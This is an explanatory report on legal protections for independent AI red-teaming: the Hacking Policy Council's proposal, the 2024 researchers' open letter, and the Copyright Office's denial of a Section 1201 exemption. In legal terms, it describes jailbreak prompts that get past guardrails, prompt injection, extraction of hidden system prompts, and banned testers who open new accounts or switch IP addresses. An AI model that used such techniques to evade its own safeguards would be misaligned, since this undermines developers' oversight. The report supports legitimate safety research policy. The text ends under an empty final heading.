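# The Hacking Policy Council's case for a legal safe harbor for AI red-teaming

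## The Council and the gap in legal protection it describes

The Hacking Policy Council is a US industry group that lobbies for laws friendlier to good-faith hackers, who test systems to find and fix flaws, take care to avoid harm, and do not use what they learn for extortion or misuse. Since December 2023, the Council has argued that the law protects some of these testers much better than others. People who look for security holes can rely on several exemptions and promises, but people who test an AI system for racial bias, dangerous advice or false statements may have nothing comparable, even if they type the same things into the same chatbot. The Council wants to close that gap with a safe harbor, a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action.

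AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail in order to find flaws in its security or behavior. AI companies red-team their own products and pay selected outsiders to help. The legal question arises mostly for academics, journalists and freelance hackers who test a product uninvited, through an ordinary user account.

### Members and their interests

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy organization in Washington, launched the Hacking Policy Council on 13 April 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *New initiatives seek to promote favorable environment for good-faith security research* (2023), the founding members were Bugcrowd, Google, HackerOne, Intel, Intigriti and Luta Security. By November 2026 the Council listed people from HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti, Intel, Microsoft and Trend Micro on its advisory committee. Harley Geiger, the Council's founder, was its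 coordinator when it argued for a legal safe harbor for AI testers. Bri Law has since taken over.

Several of these firms stand to gain from a safe harbor. Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Intigriti run bug-bounty platforms, which connect organizations that pay for reports of flaws with the hackers who find them, and HackerOne also sells AI red-teaming. At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer and a member of the advisory committee, described what can happen when a customer hires the firm to test a product for bias. The testers may find that the fault lies in the underlying language model, which belongs to another company that never agreed to any testing. Cohen said there had been some concern about whether to report such findings at all. A safe harbor would remove that concern for HackerOne.

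The Council's proposal would not oblige AI developers such as Google and Microsoft to let outsiders test their systems. Geiger told the hearing that operators would keep every right to suspend accounts and to forbid research in their terms. That probably helps explain why testing firms and AI developers can back the same proposal. It also makes the proposal narrower than many independent researchers would like.

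### Where the legal risk comes from

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against breaking into computers. Its broadest provision covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can sue if it has suffered enough loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year. Congress never defined "without authorization", and for a long time it was unclear whether breaking a website's rules counted.

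Two rulings made that reading much harder to defend. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to open fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, although the sites' terms forbade false accounts. A federal district judge concluded that this would not violate the CFAA, which the judge interpreted as applying to people who get past a barrier such as a password check. The judge then dismissed the case as moot, and a district court's opinion does not bind other courts.

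*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) carries more weight because it came from the Supreme Court. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the ruling, a person who is allowed into a part of a computer does not exceed authorized access by entering it for an improper reason. The Court described this as a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, the majority left open whether a gate has to be technical or can also be a contract or written policy.

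Continuing to use a service after its owner has revoked access is legally different from breaking the service's rules. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had acted without authorization when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and switched internet addresses to get around a block. The decision predates *Van Buren*, and how much of it still applies is disputed.

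Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) creates a separate risk. It forbids people to circumvent a technological protection measure, such as a password check or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes avoiding or bypassing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Software is a copyrighted work, so bypassing a program's protection can be unlawful even if nobody copies any code. The owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act without proving actual loss, and willful circumvention for financial gain is a crime. Every three years, the Copyright Office holds a rulemaking to decide on temporary exemptions.

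Anyone who opens an account also accepts the product's terms of service, and breaking them can lead to suspension or a lawsuit for breach of contract. An exemption from Section 1201 would not remove these risks. David Taylor, counsel for the body that licenses copy protection for DVDs, reminded the U.S. Copyright Office hearing that the Office had treated breaches of user licenses as a separate contractual matter as early as 2003.

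### What security researchers already have

People who look for security flaws have built up a patchwork of protections against these risks. The Council's case depends on how each one is worded.

| Protection | What it does | How it depends on "security" |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 exemption for security research | Allows researchers to circumvent locks on software under set conditions | The purpose must be "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability" |
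| Justice Department's CFAA charging policy (May 2022) | Directs federal prosecutors to decline cases that consist of good-faith security research | Uses the same definition as the exemption |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about threats and defenses | Sharing must serve a "cybersecurity purpose", such as protecting a system against a "security vulnerability" |
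| Companies' vulnerability disclosure policies | Often promise not to sue people who report flaws according to the rules | Usually cover security vulnerabilities and leave out flaws in what a model says |

The Section 1201 exemption applies only if the program runs on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner has authorized the work. A commercial chatbot runs on its maker's servers, so an outsider who tests one seems to need the maker's permission even when the flaw is an ordinary security hole. This suggests that the exemption's limit to security research is not the only source of the gap.

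The legal protection for sharing cyber information is temporary. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* on 13 November 2026 that the law behind it would expire the following month.

Company promises vary considerably. CyberScoop reported that the disclosure policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties good-faith research to finding a reportable vulnerability. AI Snake Oil's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, written in 2024, noted that Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. A researcher who relies on such a promise therefore learns whether it applies only after doing the research.

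### The argument of December 2023

The Council urged governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming" in *AI red teaming – Recommendations for legal clarity and liability protections*, published on 12 December 2023. Geiger and his colleague Tanvi Chopra explained the reasoning in two posts for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, one on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and one after the Copyright Office's ruling a year later. Between the two posts, Geiger defended the reasoning in testimony.

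The Council's reasoning starts from a change in what testers look for. In computer security, red-teaming traditionally meant imitating an attacker. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Much of this work consists of getting past guardrails, which are the filters, hidden instructions and training meant to stop a system from producing unwanted output. Geiger and Chopra wrote in the later of the two posts, for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, that testers now check for problems including fake intimate images, inaccuracy, discrimination, toxicity and copyright infringement. The Council at first called this alignment research. Geiger explained at the hearing that it switched to "trustworthiness research" because the US standards agency NIST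 and international standards bodies already used and had defined the word "trustworthiness".

Existing protections may not cover such work. The same trick prompt can be used to extract another customer's data or to test whether the model rates job applicants differently by race, but most lawyers would call only the data leak a security flaw. The Council made this point cautiously. Geiger and Chopra wrote that it was "not clear" whether guardrail hacking had the same protection, and HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) referred to "a potential gap".

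This step has the best support of any in the argument. The Justice Department told the Copyright Office in April 2024 that the exemption for security research might not be broad enough for research outside security. Steven Englund, who opposed widening the exemption on behalf of trade associations for film, music, news and video games, more or less agreed. He said at the U.S. Copyright Office hearing that the exemption was about security and so presumably did not cover anything beyond it.

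The Council also claims that legal uncertainty keeps people from testing. Advocates had long said the same about security research. New America, a Washington think tank, said that fear of lawsuits and felony charges under the CFAA and the DMCA was limiting growth in the number of researchers. For AI, the most concrete account came from Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who had helped organize the researchers' open letter of March 2024. Longpre told the hearing that people in his lab had considered projects to evaluate OpenAI's systems, read the terms, and emailed the company, but got no reply. They remained worried about liability, including for opening a second account if they lost the first. Co-authors who were red-teaming the image generator Midjourney lost their accounts and the money they had paid in.

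From this the Council and HackerOne drew a set of requests to different bodies:

- **The Copyright Office** should grant an exemption from Section 1201 for good-faith trustworthiness research. The Council filed its first comments on this nine days after the paper.
- **The Justice Department** should extend its CFAA charging policy to red-teaming for non-security harms. HackerOne made this request in its letter of 16 April 2024, adding that extortion and the removal of large volumes of data should stay outside the protection.
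- **Lawmakers** should adapt the rules on sharing cybersecurity information so that organizations can also exchange information about other AI flaws.
- **AI companies** should eventually treat reports of misbehaving models as they treat reports of security holes. Researchers would give them time to fix a problem before publishing, and the companies would not retaliate.

### A banned researcher opens a new account

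In April 2024, Geiger gave the Copyright Office an example of how the risks combine. A researcher tests an AI system for discrimination using prompt injection, which means feeding the system text that overrides its instructions. The operator notices and suspends the account. The terms of service allow only one account per person, but the researcher opens another to continue testing, using a new username and password, perhaps a new email address and credit card, and a tool that changes the computer's internet address.

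Geiger saw the account requirement as a technological protection measure under Section 1201, and creating a new account as circumvention. In his view, the measure protected the copyrighted user interface and the code that runs the model, and the security exemption did not cover the researcher because discrimination is not a security flaw. Opponents doubted that signing up again was circumvention, and the Copyright Office later agreed with them on that point.

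Geiger and Chopra also named the CFAA as a continuing risk for AI testers, but they did not analyze how it would apply to a suspended researcher who opens a second account. *Sandvig* favors the researcher, since its plaintiffs also wanted to open accounts against the rules to study discrimination, but they had not been suspended first. A company could argue that the suspension ended the researcher's authorization, as Facebook's letter and block did for Power Ventures. The researcher could answer that anyone may sign up and that the suspension applied only to the first account. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

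The contract claim is the simplest, because the researcher agreed to hold one account and opened two. The Council did not ask the Copyright Office to excuse this, and Geiger said that general immunity for breaking terms of service "would be inappropriate". He argued that terms of service were in many ways irrelevant, because a company can suspend an account for any reason and the exemption would only remove Section 1201 liability for what the researcher did next.

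### Weak points in the argument

The gap in protection from criminal charges is smaller than the Council's account suggests. Besides its passage on security research, the Justice Department's 2022 policy states that breaking a website's terms is not enough for a federal charge, and gives the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites. That part of the policy isn't limited to security work, so it helps people who test for bias as much as people who look for bugs.

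The policy stops helping once a company has clearly revoked access. Under the policy, a person who has received and understood a cease-and-desist letter no longer has authorization. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to this approach when the policy came out. The group wanted the offense to require that a defendant defeat a technological restriction, according to IT Pro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review*. The banned researcher's legal position may therefore depend largely on whether the company sent an automated suspension notice or a lawyer's letter.

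A wider policy would still leave most potential opponents free to take a researcher to court. The policy is internal guidance for federal prosecutors, and the Justice Department can change it. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws, and the Council warned in August 2023 that states could pursue cases that federal prosecutors would decline. That statement appears in *Advocacy and Activism*, a list of campaign documents on the site disclose.io. The company that banned the researcher, surely a likelier adversary for most academics than the Justice Department, could still sue under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

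It is harder to show that the legal gap deters research than to show that the gap exists. Witnesses at the hearing described suspended accounts, lost money and worry, but they cited no one whom a company had sued or a prosecutor had charged under Section 1201 for testing an AI system. Longpre did not say outright that his lab had dropped its projects. Englund argued that if researchers dropped such projects because they feared breaking the terms, an exemption from copyright law would not lead them to resume.

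Better evidence has since come from interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, summarized in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026). Some had abandoned projects or kept findings to themselves because of legal risk. The interviews were not specifically about AI testing and cannot show how common such decisions are, but they make the Council's claim about deterrence much more believable.

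They also partly support Englund. Researchers named contract law as a source of risk far more often than anything else, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA. Some added that the existing DMCA exemption for security research, the model for what the Council wanted, did not always reassure them.

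## The researchers' open letter of March 2024

Three months after the Council published its paper, a group of academics made much the same complaint in an open letter to AI companies. They asked the companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test AI systems in good faith. More than 100 people had signed by 7 March 2024, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) put the number at more than 350 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress.

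Researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford drafted the letter and sent it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney, as Mearian reported for Computerworld. The signatories included the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The evidence for the letter is in a longer paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Kevin Klyman of Stanford led a group of 23 authors, mostly computer scientists but including a law student and an artist. The proposal also appeared in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by Kapoor and another co-author, Arvind Narayanan. Longpre told VentureBeat that the idea came from the Knight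 First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University. In 2022 the institute had proposed a safe harbor for journalists and academics who study social media.

### What the researchers had observed

A chatbot's answers are private, unlike many social media posts, which anyone can read without logging in. A tester usually needs an account to get answers, so a company can end the research by closing the account. The big developers' terms of service also forbade users to bypass guardrails. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The researchers withheld most of the details to protect the people involved.

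Enforcement was uneven. OpenAI often let violations pass, and many researchers tested its models, though nervously. Many others chose Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account.

The researchers also collected impressions from colleagues. Some people waited to start until they saw what others got away with. Some chose milder tests than they thought the risks called for, such as testing text when images were more sensitive. Others shared findings only with friends because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Companies had programs giving selected researchers access, but applicants had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at the company. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk given that October, Longpre (2024) added that some researchers feared hurting their chances of a job at the companies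 they tested.

This evidence came from an informal sample, not a survey, and the researchers acknowledged that it left out people who had decided against such work altogether. The rules had deterred those people most, so the sample may understate the problem, but it can't be used to estimate how common the fear was.

### How seven companies compared in early 2024

In their paper, Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers on eight points, giving full, partial or no credit for each. One point was whether the developer offered a public API, an interface through which a program can send a model large numbers of prompts. Another was whether it offered deeper access, meaning more than finished answers, such as the model's scores for possible next words or the model itself as a download.

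| Company and system | Public API | Deeper access | Researcher program | Security bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces rules | Gives reasons | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
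| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

For full credit on the legal safe harbor, a company had to protect research into model flaws other than security flaws, and none did so clearly. OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor in late January 2024 to "academic model safety research", although the researchers still found the scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed users to deliberately attack its model if they reported the output, but it made no legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected only security research, and at their own discretion.

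The scores describe what companies had published, which can differ from how they treated researchers. Midjourney received its only credit for its appeals process, yet it suspended researchers more than any other company. In their text, the researchers listed Google among the companies with safe harbors and Anthropic among those with bug bounties, but their table gave neither company credit for these. These inconsistencies do not change the overall finding, because even on the more generous reading no company clearly protected people who tested for bias or harmful output.

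### The legal safe harbor

The researchers asked for two separate commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its published rules. In the model wording that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the company makes four commitments:

- It will bring no claim under the DMCA for circumventing its technical protections.
- It regards the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.
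- It waives any terms of service that would forbid the research, for the purposes of that research only.
- If someone else sues the researcher, it will make known that the work was done in good faith.

The second commitment removes the basis for a company's own CFAA claim, because liability depends on a lack of authorization and the company has granted authorization in advance. It would probably make prosecution harder too, but the researchers did not rely on that. They said that company promises would protect against civil liability and leave criminal liability in place. Producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the motive, and for such cases they wanted guidance or a safe harbor from the government.

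The waiver of terms deals with breach of contract, which the Council had left alone.

The researchers' most important condition was that a company should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Otherwise, the company could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. The condition would let researchers defend their work in court by showing that they had followed the rules.

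### The technical safe harbor

Because a legal promise would not stop a company from suspending accounts, the researchers also proposed a technical safe harbor. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it had wrongly suspended. In a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the authors included limits on how fast a user can send prompts among these penalties.

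They offered two ways to do this. In the first, a company lets outside organizations, such as universities or nonprofits, decide which researchers get access. The researchers suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing power and other resources. Each organization would have its own keys to the company's API, so the company could trace misuse to that organization. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar go-between for outside research on Meta's social media data.

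The second is an appeal after a suspension. The researchers sketch a process in which people register a project in advance, giving their affiliation, the sensitive topics they plan to test and a timeline. When the company's systems flag an account, its staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the prompts fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A researcher who still loses the account can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

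With a registered project, the banned researcher in Geiger's example could ask for the first account back instead of opening a second. But the sketch favors people at universities and established research groups. A freelance hacker who works through HackerOne or Bugcrowd might fail the affiliation test. Reid Southen, the artist among the paper's co-authors, whom Midjourney had banned three times, might fail it too.

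Both safe harbors came with duties, which the researchers took largely from companies' existing rules for security testing. Researchers must test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. They may not disrupt a service or harm its users. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

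### How the letter and the Council's proposal compare

The signatories made an argument very close to the Council's. They wrote that security researchers had company promises, settled disclosure norms and protection from the Justice Department, while people testing AI for safety and trustworthiness had little of this. The two groups were also in contact. The researchers thanked Geiger for his feedback on the paper and cited the Council when they explained how AI red-teaming differs from the older kind. They described the Council's proposal as similar to their legal safe harbor, and listed policies from HackerOne and Bugcrowd among the groundwork for their own. They later supported the exemption that the Council sought from the Copyright Office. In April 2024, Cohen (2024) asked the Justice Department on HackerOne's behalf to help develop common expectations for AI red-teaming, including coordinated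 reporting of "algorithmic flaws", which would have met one of the researchers' complaints.

The Council and the letter's signatories differed most over who should act. The Council turned mainly to agencies and lawmakers, while the signatories asked each company for a voluntary promise. A company can make such a promise without waiting for anyone else, and the promise can cover contracts and accounts, which neither the Copyright Office nor the Justice Department controls. But it binds only the company that makes it, whereas an exemption from Section 1201 or a change in federal charging policy would apply to research on every company's products.

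The groups also defined protected research differently. Mitchell (2024) reported in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* that the Council distinguished between security and non-security testing in comments it sent to the US standards agency that February. This distinction suits a group that wants to extend rules written for security. The researchers extended the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover any behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. One safe harbor would then protect tests for racial bias, weapons instructions and data leaks.

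It also matters that the Council represents firms that sell testing and firms that build AI, while the letter came mostly from people who test without an invitation. Google was a founding member of the Council and also received the letter. The researchers gave it no credit for a legal safe harbor in their table.

The largest practical difference concerns account bans. The CFAA and Section 1201 determine when a company or a prosecutor can take someone to court, but neither requires a company to keep a customer. Even if Congress repealed both, Midjourney could still ban a researcher, and the Council accepted this.

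The evidence in 2024 also suggested that researchers were more likely to lose their accounts than to face legal action. The researchers could cite account suspensions at four companies but no lawsuit against anyone for red-teaming an AI model. Their closest example was OpenAI's argument in court that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic.

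### Objections and the companies' response

One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and his co-authors replied that protection would depend on what people did, not who they claimed to be. Anyone who harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would lose that protection, and the company could still sue them.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because lawsuits come after the event. It works less well for protecting researchers' accounts. A request for weapons instructions looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a terrorist, and by the time anyone reviews it the user may already have the answer. The researchers admitted that telling the two apart was the challenge, so they suggested vetting or registering people in advance. In the June memo, Klyman and colleagues went further, writing that safety testing brings no additional safety risks, since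 foreign adversaries would look for the flaws regardless. That claim seems too strong. The researchers had been more careful in the original paper, where they conceded that the trade-off needed "more empirical analysis".

Companies might also fear losing control of their systems and trade secrets. The researchers pointed out that companies could still act against misuse, and that disclosure rules often restrict what testers can publish about confidential material. They acknowledged that compliance would be harder to ensure as more outsiders got access. Kapoor told VentureBeat that companies may have good reasons to forbid some uses, but should not apply the same terms to malicious users and safety researchers. Under the model wording, however, companies could no longer restrict research on the grounds that it was against their interests.

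Few companies took up the offer. OpenAI and Google did not immediately comment to Mearian, and Kapoor said in March that there were no firm commitments apart from OpenAI's earlier change. By June, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre therefore asked Congress to add AI systems to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models to cover unsafe behavior as well as security holes. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that policymakers should require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

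## The request for an exemption from Section 1201

Companies could ignore the open letter, but the Copyright Office had to rule on the request for an exemption from Section 1201, which bans bypassing digital locks. It denied the request in October 2024, mainly because it thought the testing in question probably did not violate Section 1201.

### From a petition on bias to the Council's draft

Jonathan Weiss, not the Council, started the case. In the summer of 2023, he petitioned the U.S. Copyright Office to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearing, according to the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the recommendations of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights.

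The Council, HackerOne and a policy firm called OpenPolicy took up the petition and widened it, with Weiss's approval. The Council modeled its draft on the existing exemption for security research. It would let people circumvent locks on computer programs on any device or system "on which an AI system operates", whether or not the AI was generative, solely for good-faith trustworthiness research. They could not use the results to infringe copyright. As under the security exemption, they would need to have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner or operator.

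That requirement was a serious flaw, because the draft would not have helped the banned researcher in Geiger's own example. Perlmutter pointed out that researchers who had the operator's authorization would not need an exemption.

Kevin Klyman and other academics supported the Council's text and attached the open letter to their comments. On 15 April 2024, two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's computer crime and intellectual property section sent the U.S. Copyright Office a letter. At the hearing, Geiger read out a passage in which the section said that good-faith research on "potentially harmful outputs of AI" should be exempt. Senator Mark Warner wrote in support in May, stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

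### Objections at the hearing

The opponents were trade associations for film, music, games, news and apps, along with the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No AI developer objected in its own name.

Steven Englund, speaking for the entertainment and news associations, first objected that the draft was too broad because it reached "any computer under the sun". Netflix and Spotify use AI to make recommendations, so he feared that people could use the exemption to break the digital locks on streaming services, and on video games too. Geiger replied that the existing exemptions for security testing, encryption research and reverse engineering applied to computer programs in general, so an exemption for programs that run AI was narrower. The comparison was reasonable, but it did not show that anyone needed to test streaming services or video games.

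Michael Ayers, who opposed the exemption on behalf of the Blu-ray licensing body, described a hypothetical disc player that sharpens the picture with AI. He asked whether the exemption would let someone break into the player to see whether it treated faces of different races differently. Geiger called this "a terrific example" of the research he had in mind. It was also the clearest example at the hearing of a test that might require breaking encryption, but the supporters had described no such project of their own.

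The opponents also said nobody had identified an access control that testers would circumvent. David Taylor, for the DVD body, accepted that a password check controls access, but said the only way he knew to circumvent one was to guess passwords by brute force. Geiger answered that the law also covers avoiding or bypassing an access control, which does not require guessing a password. Taylor compared getting past guardrails to using cheats in a video game, which change how the program behaves but do not give the player access to it.

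Kevin Li of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, asked whether it would violate Section 1201 to use a jailbreak prompt, meaning one written to get past guardrails, to reveal information about the underlying system. Taylor said no, Ayers was skeptical, and Englund thought there was too little evidence to say. Geiger said yes, if the information was a protected work and the guardrail blocked access to it. If the answer was no, he added, it would be "an excellent thing" for the opponents and the Office "to clarify in writing". The suggestion was shrewd, because such a clarification would help these testers about as much as an exemption.

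Morgan Reed of ACT, the app association, favored testing for bias but thought the Copyright Office was the wrong place to deal with it. He said other agencies were already working on AI and the industry could solve some of the problems by communicating better. He told Longpre, whose lab had emailed OpenAI and received no reply, "you could've emailed me". Geiger responded that only the Copyright Office could grant relief from Section 1201. He and Longpre said researchers could not realistically negotiate with every company, and Geiger worried that such negotiations could make them less independent.

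Office staff asked whether to wait three years, since the Office was still studying AI and copyright. Englund said an exemption was premature. Geiger said that the legal test covers harm in the next three years, and that hundreds of researchers were already worried.

The two sides also disagreed about how much evidence the supporters needed. Taylor recalled that advocates of the security exemption had come back repeatedly with concrete examples before they got what they wanted. Cohen, for HackerOne, thought the Office could build on that earlier evidence. Taylor replied that every exemption needs its own evidence, and Perlmutter later agreed.

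### Why the Register refused

In her U.S. Copyright Office report, Perlmutter first narrowed the request to match the evidence, considering only generative AI systems that run on a provider's servers and testing done without the provider's permission. The supporters had given no examples of Section 1201 hindering research on other kinds of AI or on devices with AI built in. But she accepted trustworthiness research as a single category. One study in evidence had tested prompts in 13 forbidden areas, from hate speech to financial advice, using much the same methods throughout.

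Perlmutter also accepted that the research probably did not infringe copyright. US law permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works as fair use, depending on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it is used, and the effect on its market. She found it unclear whether the research copied anything protected, but thought all four factors would favor the researchers if it did.

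But an exemption also requires evidence that Section 1201 itself prevents the testing. The supporters had named three barriers that testers might have to circumvent: account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send prompts, and guardrails.

A password check is a classic access control, and hacking one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts to consider the question had held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. Perlmutter relied on a 2004 case in which a federal court in New York found no circumvention because the defendant had entered a real password that the plaintiff had issued. She therefore concluded that Section 1201 did not stop a banned researcher from opening another account, but added in a footnote that this was "not an approval of this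 conduct".

Under Section 1201, a measure controls access if a user must supply information or apply a process to get in. A rate limit only requires users to limit how often they send prompts. Perlmutter thought that researchers who spaced out their prompts were complying with the limit. She thought that switching internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, citing a 2016 decision in which a court rejected a similar claim about blocked traffic because the defendants could still reach the website by other routes.

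Guardrails do not control access in the legal sense either, since users can get answers to an almost endless variety of prompts without any special key. Perlmutter also saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. The prompt may defeat the guardrail's purpose, but the user has not disabled or bypassed it as a technical measure. A company that objects does so under its terms of service.

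Perlmutter concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms. They can suspend accounts, change a model in the middle of a study or withhold information about it, regardless of what copyright law allows. She quoted the paper behind the open letter, in which Longpre and his co-authors wrote that "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". They were arguing for a second, technical safe harbor, but she used the line as evidence that legal protection would not be enough.

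The Register of Copyrights was right that an exemption would not have restored anyone's account, and the Council had never claimed it would. But a researcher who is willing to lose an account may still be deterred by the prospect of damages, so an exemption could help even if it removed only the risk of a lawsuit. This benefit would matter more if Section 1201 applied to the research, which is why the Register's reading of the law is the main reason for the refusal.

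### The evidence on deterrence

The supporters' best evidence included two published works. The first, *Masterkey*, tested jailbreak prompts on popular chatbots. It excluded Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, from its main experiment, partly because Ernie was built for Chinese and partly because repeated attempts got the researchers' account suspended. Perlmutter accepted that account rules and rate limits had hindered the researchers. But they had not said that they would have worked around those rules if the law had allowed it, and they had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

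The second was an article by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, the artist who later joined Longpre's paper. It showed how closely Midjourney's images could resemble copyrighted films. After Southen first reported his results, Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning about legal action to its terms of service. He opened two more accounts, finished the project and lost those accounts too, along with his subscription fees.

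Southen had done almost exactly what Geiger's hypothetical researcher does. Perlmutter saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a Section 1201 claim for opening new accounts, or that it had that law in mind when it warned of legal action. The bans clearly made his work harder, but Section 1201 did not stop it.

She also cited four other studies that tested commercial systems without apparent harm. These are weaker evidence than they look, because abandoned projects rarely lead to papers. Perlmutter said supporters did not need to produce a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but she wanted at least one concrete example of research that Section 1201 had deterred. The closest example was Longpre's account of the MIT lab, which she did not discuss when she weighed the evidence. It probably would not have changed her mind, since Longpre had mainly described worries about terms of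 service.

Perlmutter also thought an exemption might backfire, because if the Office exempted conduct that was already legal, people might infer that similar conduct outside the exemption was illegal. That's a real risk for testers, especially because the Council's draft would have excluded anyone working without authorization.

### Where NTIA disagreed

In its letter of 24 September 2024, NTIA supported an exemption based on the Council's draft, but without the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or an operator's authorization. Dropping that requirement would have fixed the draft's main flaw.

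On the law, NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreak prompts, which Li had asked about at the hearing. Many chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the developer. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract these instructions would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. Perlmutter replied that jailbreak prompting, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to fall under Section 1201.

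NTIA's example is harder to dismiss than the others because users cannot otherwise read the hidden instructions, and a developer could argue that these are a copyrighted work protected by an access control. The example is less relevant to most tests for bias or dangerous advice, in which the researcher wants to see how the model answers.

NTIA also gave more weight to the researchers' statements that Section 1201 deterred them, which Perlmutter called vague. It did not think the terms of service made the exemption pointless, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201.

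She had reservations about NTIA's wider exemption too. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had obtained or accessed lawfully, but this one would mainly cover other companies' servers. Running a large AI model costs money, and she said she would have to consider whether the exemption would make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

As a fallback, NTIA asked Perlmutter to interpret the existing security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased or infringing output might itself be a security flaw. She declined because nobody had asked to expand that exemption, and because it requires a lawfully acquired device or authorization, so it would probably not help the researchers anyway.

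The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter stressed that a refusal was not a judgment on the value of the research. She suggested that Congress might want to act and invited the supporters to return in the next round with better evidence.

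### How much testers gained

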